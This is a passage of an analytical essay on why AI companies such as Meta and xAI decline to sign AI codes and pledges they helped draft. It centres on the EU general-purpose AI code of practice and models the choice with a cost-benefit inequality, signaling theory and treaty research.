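# Why AI developers decline to sign commitments they helped draft

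## What it means to help draft a commitment and not sign it

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, often help to write the codes, pledges and bills that set out how they should behave. They usually then sign, but Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU AI Act. Model developers had spent months discussing its drafts with the people writing it.

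It seems odd for a developer to help draft a commitment and then not sign it. The developer can object to anything it dislikes during the drafting, and if it plans to refuse anyway, it need not take part. There are four main possible explanations: signing may expose the company to lawsuits, signing may set a precedent that others will build on, refusing may send a useful message to customers or governments, or the company may think the text is wrong. The reason matters because a government can reduce legal exposure by changing the law around a commitment, but can address disagreement only by changing the commitment itself.

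### Which refusals count

A company's refusal to sign is puzzling in this way only if the company had a documented part in drafting the text, could have signed it, and declined to sign all or some of it. Taking part means sitting in a working group, sending written comments, negotiating with its authors or asking for amendments. For a bill, public endorsement counts as signing.

The first condition, having helped draft the commitment, is the hardest to pin down. Thirteen independent experts drew up the EU code, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), so a developer that "helped draft" it had commented on somebody else's text, and its comments may well have been rejected. A company that argues against a clause for months, loses, and then declines to sign is behaving predictably. Much of the record is probably closer to that than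 to a company rejecting text it wrote.

The requirement that a text exist also excludes some episodes. In February 2024 the UK government gave up on a code of practice on copyright and AI because its working group of developers and rights holders could not agree on one. There was therefore no code for anyone to refuse to sign, though the disagreement may have had the same causes as refusals elsewhere.

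### Grades of endorsement

There are several positions between signing and refusing, and press reports tend to run them together.

A full signature commits the company, whoever signs for it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists individuals as the signers of a White House accord of 29 September 2026, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. But it is the companies that are to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and form a board committee to read the audits, so it makes sense to treat these as company signatures. By contrast, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, they committed their employers to nothing. Staff who sign a letter in their own names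 don't commit their employer either, and they can go further than it is willing to go.

In a partial signature, a company accepts some chapters or clauses of a commitment but not others. In July 2025, for example, xAI signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security but not its chapters on transparency and copyright.

A company can also welcome a text without signing it. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles on AI from a meeting convened by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), quotes George Osborne of OpenAI saying "we welcome" and lists no signatories. Reporters described the event differently. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the guidelines were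 "developed with" the companies. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that nobody is listed as having signed, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for "signatories" that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Associated Press account, ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), says company representatives were "on hand" at publication and mentions no signing. The safest reading is that these companies helped with the text and publicly approved of it, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign.

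Some developers don't say whether they will sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Google and Anthropic had not stated a position on the day Meta refused the EU code. Both signed within weeks, so silence on a given date is weak evidence of what a developer will do. Silence that outlasts a deadline is in practice a refusal, but it is harder to learn from than an open refusal like Meta's because it gives no reason.

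The main cases below include the 2026 White House accord for comparison, because the companies that agreed it with the president did sign it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

| Text | Date | Drafter and its part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice on copyright and AI | February 2024 | AI developers, in a working group with rights holders | Talks ended with no text to sign |
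| SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models | July–August 2024 | Anthropic, which asked for amendments | Qualified support by letter, no formal endorsement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Meta, through the consultation of model developers | Refusal |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | xAI, one of the developers to which the consultation was open | Partial signature |
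| White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in talks with the president | All six signed |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others, in confidential talks | Welcomed by OpenAI; no list of signatories |

### Two texts that developers did sign

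Refusals mean little without some idea of what developers accept, and two earlier texts give a baseline.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The law firm WilmerHale summarizes them in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September (White House fact sheet, archived by Longterm Wiki as *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024.

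The public record does not show who wrote the commitments. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) says the Biden administration "brokered" them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, names no author and states what "companies" commit to and intend. Brokering suggests bargaining, so it seems fair to infer that the first seven companies helped with the drafting, but nobody outside the talks can tell which company influenced which clause.

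The signatories undertook to do the following:

- "red-team" major new models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and insiders;
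- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Little of this required a company to change what it would do anyway. Companies already have commercial reasons to guard their model weights, and they could satisfy the clause on reporting flaws by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. The commitments left out contentious questions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies said nothing about how to decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, on which Meta disagreed with most of the others, and nothing explicit about how red-teaming results should affect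 a decision to release.

The scope was narrow too. The July commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than the current industry frontier, in wording that Ee and O'Brien quote. The September version covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Perhaps the wording changed because of the newcomers, since a company that never overtook the leaders would have had no model in scope under the July version.

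The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists the 16 first signatories. They were the seven companies that had made the White House commitments in July 2023, Cohere and IBM from the September group, and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. An update note on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. An article archived by Longterm Wiki puts the later total at 20, including Nvidia.

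It is also unclear who drafted this document. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says Britain and South Korea "secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests the governments asked for it. But the AGORA database classes the document as proposed by a private-sector company.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, before the next summit in France. The company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model came too close to a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all." It would also assign internal responsibility for these commitments and report on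 them publicly.

The signatories kept a good deal of discretion over this promise, which on paper is about as drastic as any a developer can make. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and could withhold sensitive commercial information. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* pointed out the "plenty of caveats" at the time.

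Meta signed both texts and xAI signed the Seoul one, so neither company has a blanket policy against commitments. The Seoul text also suggests that drastic language alone does not deter developers. Neither text gave an outsider the power to decide that a company had broken its word. This fits the view that developers decline commitments to avoid lawsuits. The view that they decline because they disagree with the terms fits nearly as well, because a company that writes its own thresholds has little in them to disagree with.

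### What each explanation predicts

Litigation exposure is the extra expected cost of lawsuits and penalties that comes from signing. A regulator or claimant can measure a company against its public promise. If this exposure is why developers decline to sign, we should expect them to object to clauses precise enough for a court to find a breach, especially where claimants already exist, as in copyright. They should accept the 2023 undertaking to prioritise research on societal risks, since it is hard to imagine how anyone would prove a breach. Most companies that refuse should already be in court over the clause's subject. Developers should become willing to sign the same commitment if they are given legal protection, such as a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability or reduces scrutiny if it follows a stated practice.

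A developer might be content to do what a clause requires and still worry that officials in the same or another jurisdiction could use it as a starting point for demanding more. This precedent effect would make developers wary of clauses that are new in kind or go beyond existing law, even if complying would cost little. It would most affect companies that operate in many jurisdictions. A narrower scope or an expiry date might persuade wary developers to sign.

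The prospect that a voluntary commitment will become a precedent for law does not always stop developers from signing it. In 2023 the companies presented their commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime" and as lasting only until regulation replaced them. The 2026 accord, as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Developers signed both. They may have liked the precedent, since a light voluntary text can become the most that legislators ask for. Ee and O'Brien left open in 2023 whether the commitments would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The precedent can therefore be a reason to sign or to decline, depending on what the developer expects to face otherwise.

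In competitive signaling, a company uses its decision about signing to tell customers, staff, investors, governments or rivals something about itself. The wording of particular clauses should then matter rather little, and the audience and the other signatories should matter a lot. A company that sells itself as careful would sign early and announce it. A company courting people who think regulation has gone too far would refuse publicly. Better drafting would not change its mind, but a change in its audience or in what its rivals do might.

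In cases of plain disagreement, the company objects to doing what a clause requires because it thinks the clause is harmful, unworkable or more burdensome than it is worth, whereas the other three explanations concern the act of signing. A developer that already does what a clause requires but still will not sign therefore probably has a different reason. A developer that disagrees with a clause should resist the same requirement wherever it appears, including in texts with no legal force, and should sign once the drafters change the clause. Restrictions on publishing model weights are a natural place to look for this pattern, because some developers have built their strategy on open release. The 2023 text contained no such restriction and Meta signed it, as disagreement would predict, though the other explanations are also consistent with this.

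These predictions sometimes overlap. If a developer fighting copyright suits refuses a copyright clause, litigation exposure and disagreement explain the refusal equally well, since the developer presumably also believes its use of the material was lawful. Partial signatures are more informative than outright refusals because the company, the date and most of the audience stay the same while the clause varies. A developer that refuses, obtains one specific change and then signs would be even more informative. Anthropic's dealings over SB 1047 come fairly close to this, since it asked for particular amendments and legislators adopted several.

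### Two limits of the record

The reasons companies give for not signing are also advocacy. The Decoder reported that Meta cited legal uncertainty and requirements beyond the AI Act. A company hoping for softer enforcement would have had cause to give those reasons whether or not it believed them. A stated reason deserves more weight if it was embarrassing to give, or if the company later acts on it, for example by signing once the drafters have removed the problem.

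The other limit is that quiet refusals go unrecorded. Governments publish the names of companies that agreed, but rarely the names of all those they asked. The Dumfries House text came out of confidential discussions, and King Charles spoke afterwards of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", in a speech that LaCasse quotes. If a developer got a clause removed by threatening to walk away, the public sees only that the developer approved the final text. Published commitments are therefore probably weaker than the original proposals, and drafters look more agreeable than they were. Public refusals also over-represent companies that wanted attention, which makes competitive signaling look like a more common motive than it is. They probably under-represent fear of lawsuits, because a developer with that worry has good reason to keep its objection private.

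## A model of the decision to sign

The four explanations fit into a single calculation, in which a developer weighs what it would gain from signing against what signing would cost. It signs if

r + s > c + L + P

Every term measures a difference between signing and not signing, in money or in something the company would trade for money:

- r is the regulatory benefit, such as lighter scrutiny;
- s is the reputational gain, added up over customers, staff, investors, governments and rivals, and it can be negative;
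- c is the added cost of compliance, beyond what the developer would do anyway;
- L is the expected cost of litigation, meaning the added probability of losing a case multiplied by the damages;
- P is the expected cost of precedent.

L represents litigation exposure, and P represents precedent effects. Competitive signaling affects the decision through s. Plain disagreement with a clause is part of c, provided that c includes not only pay for engineers and lawyers but also the harm the developer thinks the clause would do to its products or users.

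In an illustrative example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, r = 30, s = 10, c = 15 and P = 10. Signing adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a case worth 1,000, so L = 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The gains (r + s) are 40 and the costs (c + P + L) are 45, a net loss of 5, so the developer declines.

The shortfall is so small that several changes would reverse the decision. If the added probability fell from 2% to 1%, L would drop to 10 and the developer would sign. It would also sign if P fell by more than half, or c by more than a third. So it makes little sense to single out one of the three costs as the cause of the refusal, since a moderate cut in any of them would have prevented it. A developer that names legal risk as its reason may be telling the truth but leaving out most of the costs.

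### Putting content into the terms

The EU code illustrates what r can include. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance with the AI Act another way, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Elsewhere the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission is promoting its own scheme here, and the real value of r depends on how officials treat signatories and non-signatories in practice.

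Fines under the same law give a sense of the scale of L. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €100 billion, 3% is €3 billion, so each percentage point added to the probability of that fine raises the expected loss by €30 million. Because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, L includes only the change in probability that signing causes. Signing may well reduce the risk of a fine but raise the risk of a private lawsuit that cites the company's promise against it. L can therefore be negative for the Commission and positive for private plaintiffs.

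Multiplying probability by damages also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk. If losing 1,000 would bankrupt a company, the company will prefer a certain loss of 20 to a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

A developer can also choose when to sign, because the Commission set no deadline for signing the code. If it is unsure about L, it can wait to see how courts and officials treat the first signatories, giving up only r and s in the meantime. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but signing is harder to undo in practice because a public withdrawal would probably harm a developer's reputation more than never having signed.

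The calculation also accounts for partial signatures. Suppose the illustrative text has two chapters, and nearly all the litigation risk attaches to the one on copyright:

| Term (illustrative) | Safety chapter | Copyright chapter | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| s | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| L | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| P | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gains minus costs | +8 | −13 | −5 |

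A developer declines the text if it must accept or reject the whole, but signs the safety chapter if it can choose between chapters. The EU code comes close to this arrangement, since a developer that opts out of a chapter loses the help with showing compliance only for that chapter. The effect on reputation may not be limited to that chapter, because an audience might treat a partial signature as a refusal.

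### Why help to draft a text and then decline it

Drafting costs little compared with the other sums. It takes some staff time and a few written submissions, and the developer can gain more than it spends even if it never signs.

One benefit of helping to draft a commitment is a better chance of a good text. Suppose, again for illustration, that taking part requires effort the developer values at 1. Signing a good final text would be worth 10 to the developer and signing a bad one minus 5, and its comments raise the chance of a good text from 20% to 40%. Because the developer can decline a bad text, it loses only the effort of drafting if the text turns out badly. Its comments are therefore worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the value of the effort. The developer's position resembles a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation to, and in this example it signs only 40% of the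 time.

The other return arises because a regulator may use the text as a benchmark for companies that have not signed it. The gap analysis uses the EU code this way. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of these models, interprets the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as showing that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is a practitioner's reading, but it matches the Commission's published position.

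Suppose that meeting the text costs a signatory 25 and that a non-signatory has to spend 10 on measuring up to it. The added cost of signing, c, is then 15. Now the developer persuades the drafters to soften a clause, which saves signatories and non-signatories 4 each. Because c is still 15, the developer in the example still declines to sign, but it is 4 better off, or 3 after subtracting the 1 it spent on drafting. A developer can therefore have a good reason to work on a text that it has already decided not to sign.

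A developer would be wise to keep that decision quiet. *Foreign relations law as a bargaining tool*, a study of the American position on the Paris climate agreement, discusses how a credible threat to stay out can win concessions on the wording. It argues that because domestic bodies can veto a treaty, other countries may give way if they believe a certain outcome would lead to a veto. A developer has no such leverage if everyone expects it to sign or knows it will refuse.

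A more innocent explanation is that a developer drafts in good faith, hopes to sign and loses the argument over the final text. The best evidence for this comes from diplomacy. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, studies 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and measures a country's part in the negotiations by the size of its delegation. Countries with larger delegations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify, the later step that makes a treaty binding on them. Elsig and Milewicz suggest that negotiators become attached to wording they helped to write and feel bound by the concessions they have traded with colleagues. Parliaments and opposition parties, which have more influence over ratification, lack this attachment.

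If companies behave at all like countries, drafters should usually sign, and those that decline are exceptions that need a specific explanation. Companies probably also have something like the difference between signing and ratifying a treaty. Policy staff negotiate the text, but the EU's form asks for a signature from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. That person may be hearing the lawyers' view of L for the first time, so a company can decline without anyone having acted in bad faith.

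The comparison with treaties is imperfect because multilateral treaties are mostly adopted by consensus, which makes it hard to ignore any delegation, whereas the independent experts who wrote the EU code could reject whatever a developer proposed. Influence over the text may matter more than taking part in the drafting. *Cooperation by Treaty* (2016) finds that states able to shape a treaty's terms have more reason to ratify it. A developer whose comments the drafters rejected has worked on the code without becoming attached to it.

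### What a signature tells an audience

So far s has been a fixed number, but a signature's effect on a company's reputation depends on who else signs and why. The standard account comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education of amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else.

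If the threshold lies between 1 and 2, only the productive workers find it worth reaching. To gain 1 in wages, a less productive worker would need to put in effort worth more than 1, while a productive worker would need to put in less than 1. The employers' belief that educated applicants are productive is then correct, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. The signal works only because education takes less effort for productive workers. If it took both groups the same effort, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes this difference as the fundamental condition for signaling to succeed.

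For a developer, signing corresponds to education, and how careful the developer is corresponds to productivity. Customers and governments cannot easily observe care. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that a developer gains 20 when an audience believes it is careful. The remaining terms, c + L + P − r, are the net cost of signing.

If the text is demanding, the net cost of signing might be 5 for a careful developer, which already does most of what the text requires, and 25 for a careless one, which would have to change its practice or risk getting caught breaking the commitment. Only the careful developer signs, so the audience can learn a good deal from a signature about how careful a developer is.

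A weak text might cost the careful developer 2 and the careless one 4. Both would now sign for a reward of 20, but once both sign, the audience can no longer tell them apart and values each at the average, 10. Both still sign, because even the careless developer gains 6 and a company that refused would look careless. Much of what the White House asked for in 2023 was already standard practice at large developers, so signing probably proved little about them, though refusing would probably have looked bad.

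The audience may also ignore signatures. No developer then signs for reputation, so the audience has no reason to change its view. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same outcome in the job market, where employers who expect nothing from education pay everyone the average wage and no applicant studies. Signing the same text can therefore show that a developer is careful or show nothing, depending on what people expected before anyone signed.

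Spence assumed many applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, but frontier developers are few, and governments ask them for signatures repeatedly. If a careless developer signs and then breaks its word, governments may trust its next signature less. That risk discourages signing falsely even when the text carries no penalty.

The other complication is that the cost of signing may depend on something besides care. A careful developer with large assets and a dozen pending copyright suits may face a much higher L than a careless start-up that nobody thinks worth suing. The signature then sorts companies by their legal exposure. Spence noted that the same characteristic can be a useful signal for some kinds of job but not others, because its cost varies with one ability but not another. Similarly, a signature on a copyright chapter may tell us about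 a developer's lawsuits without revealing its attitude to safety.

Refusing to sign can also be a signal, to a different audience. Suppose that signing earns a developer 10 with its European business customers but loses it 25 with investors and politicians who think regulation has gone too far, so s is minus 15. Even with no litigation risk, the illustrative developer would decline, because its gains would be 15 and its costs 25. Spence's condition still applies. Refusing shows independence from regulators only if it costs less for a company that really is independent of them. A developer that turns down a valuable r, and can expect closer scrutiny as a result, sends a more convincing signal than one that turns down a text with no benefits.

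### Depth and participation

Drafters choose between asking for more and keeping more signatories. Political scientists call what a text demands its depth. In the working definition of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a treaty's depth is how much it requires states to change their behaviour, compared with having no treaty. Other scholars had observed that countries nearly always comply with treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes without asking how hard the music was. They argued that states that cannot enforce a treaty write one that is easy to keep, just as orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces.

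Their tariff example shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by suspending the agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only 37.19%.

The historical record that Downs and colleagues assemble mostly fits their argument. When governments deepened the world trade rules in the 1990s, they also stopped countries from vetoing dispute rulings against them. Most of the reductions in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which suggests the treaty recorded more change than it caused. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, since they made large cuts with little enforcement. Downs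 and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system would have brought many of those cuts anyway.

Penalties make a deep commitment believable, but they also raise L, which discourages developers from signing. Depth raises c directly and probably P as well.

Three hypothetical developers illustrate the effect of depth on participation. Each gains 20 from signing, and for each unit of depth they lose 2, 4 and 8 respectively. At a depth of 2 all three sign. At a depth of 4 the third drops out, and at a depth of 8 only the first remains. Multiplying depth by the number of signatories gives 6, 8 and 8, so the shallow text that all three sign changes the least. This product overstates the benefit of the deeper texts in one respect, though, because the third developer, which drops out first, would have had to change the most and may be the one whose conduct worried the drafters.

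The number of parties also matters in the economics of environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, agreements that no outside authority can enforce do little better than no agreement. *A Theory of International Co-operation* similarly finds that agreements among about 200 countries hold only when the gains from cooperating are small. The number of countries that can sustain an agreement varies with the problem, and in some cases three are too many. By contrast, FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* points to the successful North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members.

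The small number of frontier developers is therefore encouraging, although it guarantees nothing. These results concern agreements without an outside enforcer, so they do not apply to every AI commitment. They fit a summit pledge fairly well but the EU code poorly, because the Commission can fine a company whether or not its rivals keep their commitments.

Later work allows for larger coalitions. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) dropped the assumption that signatories cooperate fully. With only partial cooperation, a coalition that starts small can grow large over time. Drafters still have to choose between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow. For AI, this lends some support to starting with a modest text, provided the drafters expect membership to grow.

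### Free-riding on rivals' restraint

If a developer's rivals promise to test their models longer before release, the developer benefits from a somewhat safer world and somewhat slower competitors. It receives both benefits whether or not it signs, so neither appears in the inequality. This free-riding can lead every developer to decline a text that all of them would like the others to sign.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an idealised race between two companies, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, that shows why unsafe development is tempting. In each round, a company chooses safe or unsafe development. Against a safe rival, it earns 1.0 by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 and 2.0. Being unsafe therefore earns 1.4 more in either case, and it also moves the company along faster. Two unsafe companies each earn more in the round than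 two safe ones. The only drawback of unsafe development is a risk that accumulates and falls on the company later. These payoffs are assumptions, and a developer that took them literally would hold back only to avoid its own later losses.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how the size of the risk affects the choices of two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and that chance does not shrink as the gap widens. A firm that races ahead of a restrained rival therefore endangers itself too.

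In the model, an outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint by two firms that are level with each other is not. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, but in one version of the model, a race is still possible even when safety research nearly keeps pace with development.

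The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't sign anything, but a joint commitment seems most likely to help in the middle range of risk, where it could change what each firm expects even without a penalty. At low risk, a signature would not remove the incentive to race, and at high risk, the firms would have reason to hold back anyway. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint less attractive. A developer might reasonably decline to promise restraint because it cannot check whether the others are keeping their promises.

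Free-riding explains a refusal only when the clause would also benefit other developers, as longer testing or slower release would. A clause on documenting training data does little for other developers, so a developer that declines it must have another motive.

### Measuring the terms

The inequality has five terms that nobody outside the company can see, so it fits almost any outcome. If a developer refuses to sign and then signs a similar text a year later, an observer can suppose that P fell from 10 to 4. Downs and colleagues had the same problem with treaties. They wrote that utilities are "notoriously difficult to access directly", so they compared the depth of agreements with their enforcement instead.

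The model can be tested only if its terms are estimated from evidence other than the decision itself. For c, the evidence is whether the developer already does what the clause requires. Pending lawsuits and statutory penalties give a rough estimate of L, and a developer's resistance to the same clause in other jurisdictions gives a rougher estimate of P. Officials' later treatment of signatories and non-signatories shows how large r was. The term s is the hardest to measure because customers and investors react to a signature along with all the other news about a company. Laboratory tests of pledges avoid this problem by setting the payoffs in advance, but their participants do not run AI companies.

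Even with good measurements, it is hard to tell which term drove a decision, because a change in the text usually changes several terms at once. Vaguer wording lowers both L and c, and it may lower s by making the signature less informative. If a developer signs after such a change, it may have held out earlier because it feared lawsuits or because it disliked what the clause required. A change in the law that leaves the text alone, such as a new safe harbour, comes closer to isolating L, though it can also raise r.

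## Meta and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is probably the best documented refusal by any AI developer. Lobby papers, a public speech, register entries and Commission notices cover it from the early drafts to the start of enforcement in August 2026. Meta also signed a different EU code a year after refusing this one, so readers can compare two decisions the same company made under the same law.

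### What the law requires and what the code adds

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

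Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The risks include harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

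These articles leave a lot open, such as how much testing is enough. The code supplies the detail in three chapters by separate authors. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters help companies meet Article 53, and the safety and security chapter helps the few developers of the most advanced models meet Article 55. The code doesn't cover the summary of training content, because the Commission prepared a separate template for it.

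The code has modest legal force. When the AI Office (2024) invited people to join the drafting, it contrasted the code with a harmonised standard, a technical specification written by Europe's standards bodies. Following such a standard should give a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming it complies with the law, whereas following the code gives it only an accepted way to show compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code offers even less assurance on copyright. Following the copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, because national courts and the EU's Court of Justice decide what that law means.

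The safety chapter requires the most work. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a framework that sorts risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. The framework also includes a forecast of when the models will pass the highest tier they have reached. The signatory then identifies the particular model's risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. If it is not, the signatory must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. The signatory must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it and a report on the model before release. It must report incidents that affect critical infrastructure within two days.

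### Who had the chairs' attention

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Model developers also had their own workshops in each of four drafting rounds, where they could "discuss directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). The Commission's reason was that the code was mainly addressed to developers.

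Other participants had much less access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but about 350 of them could not attend the developers' workshops. In the large meetings, they submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and could not comment or unmute themselves. The Commission had promised everyone minutes of the developers' workshops, but the report's sources said these never came. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

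Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees had about thirty companies, fifteen of them from the US, while several hundred organisations shared the other meetings. Developers therefore seem to have had enough opportunity to be heard.

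Near the end of the drafting, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made a more serious charge, that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but the article is an opinion piece and identifies no particular meeting or document. The Commission announced the separate workshops, so they are not in dispute, but the claim that companies had exclusive access to a late draft is plausible but unproven.

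In April, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government had also opposed the code, in a letter its mission to the EU sent to the Commission.

### What developers asked for and what they got

The chairs published their second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to a participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. In the third draft, they softened several clauses that developers had attacked.

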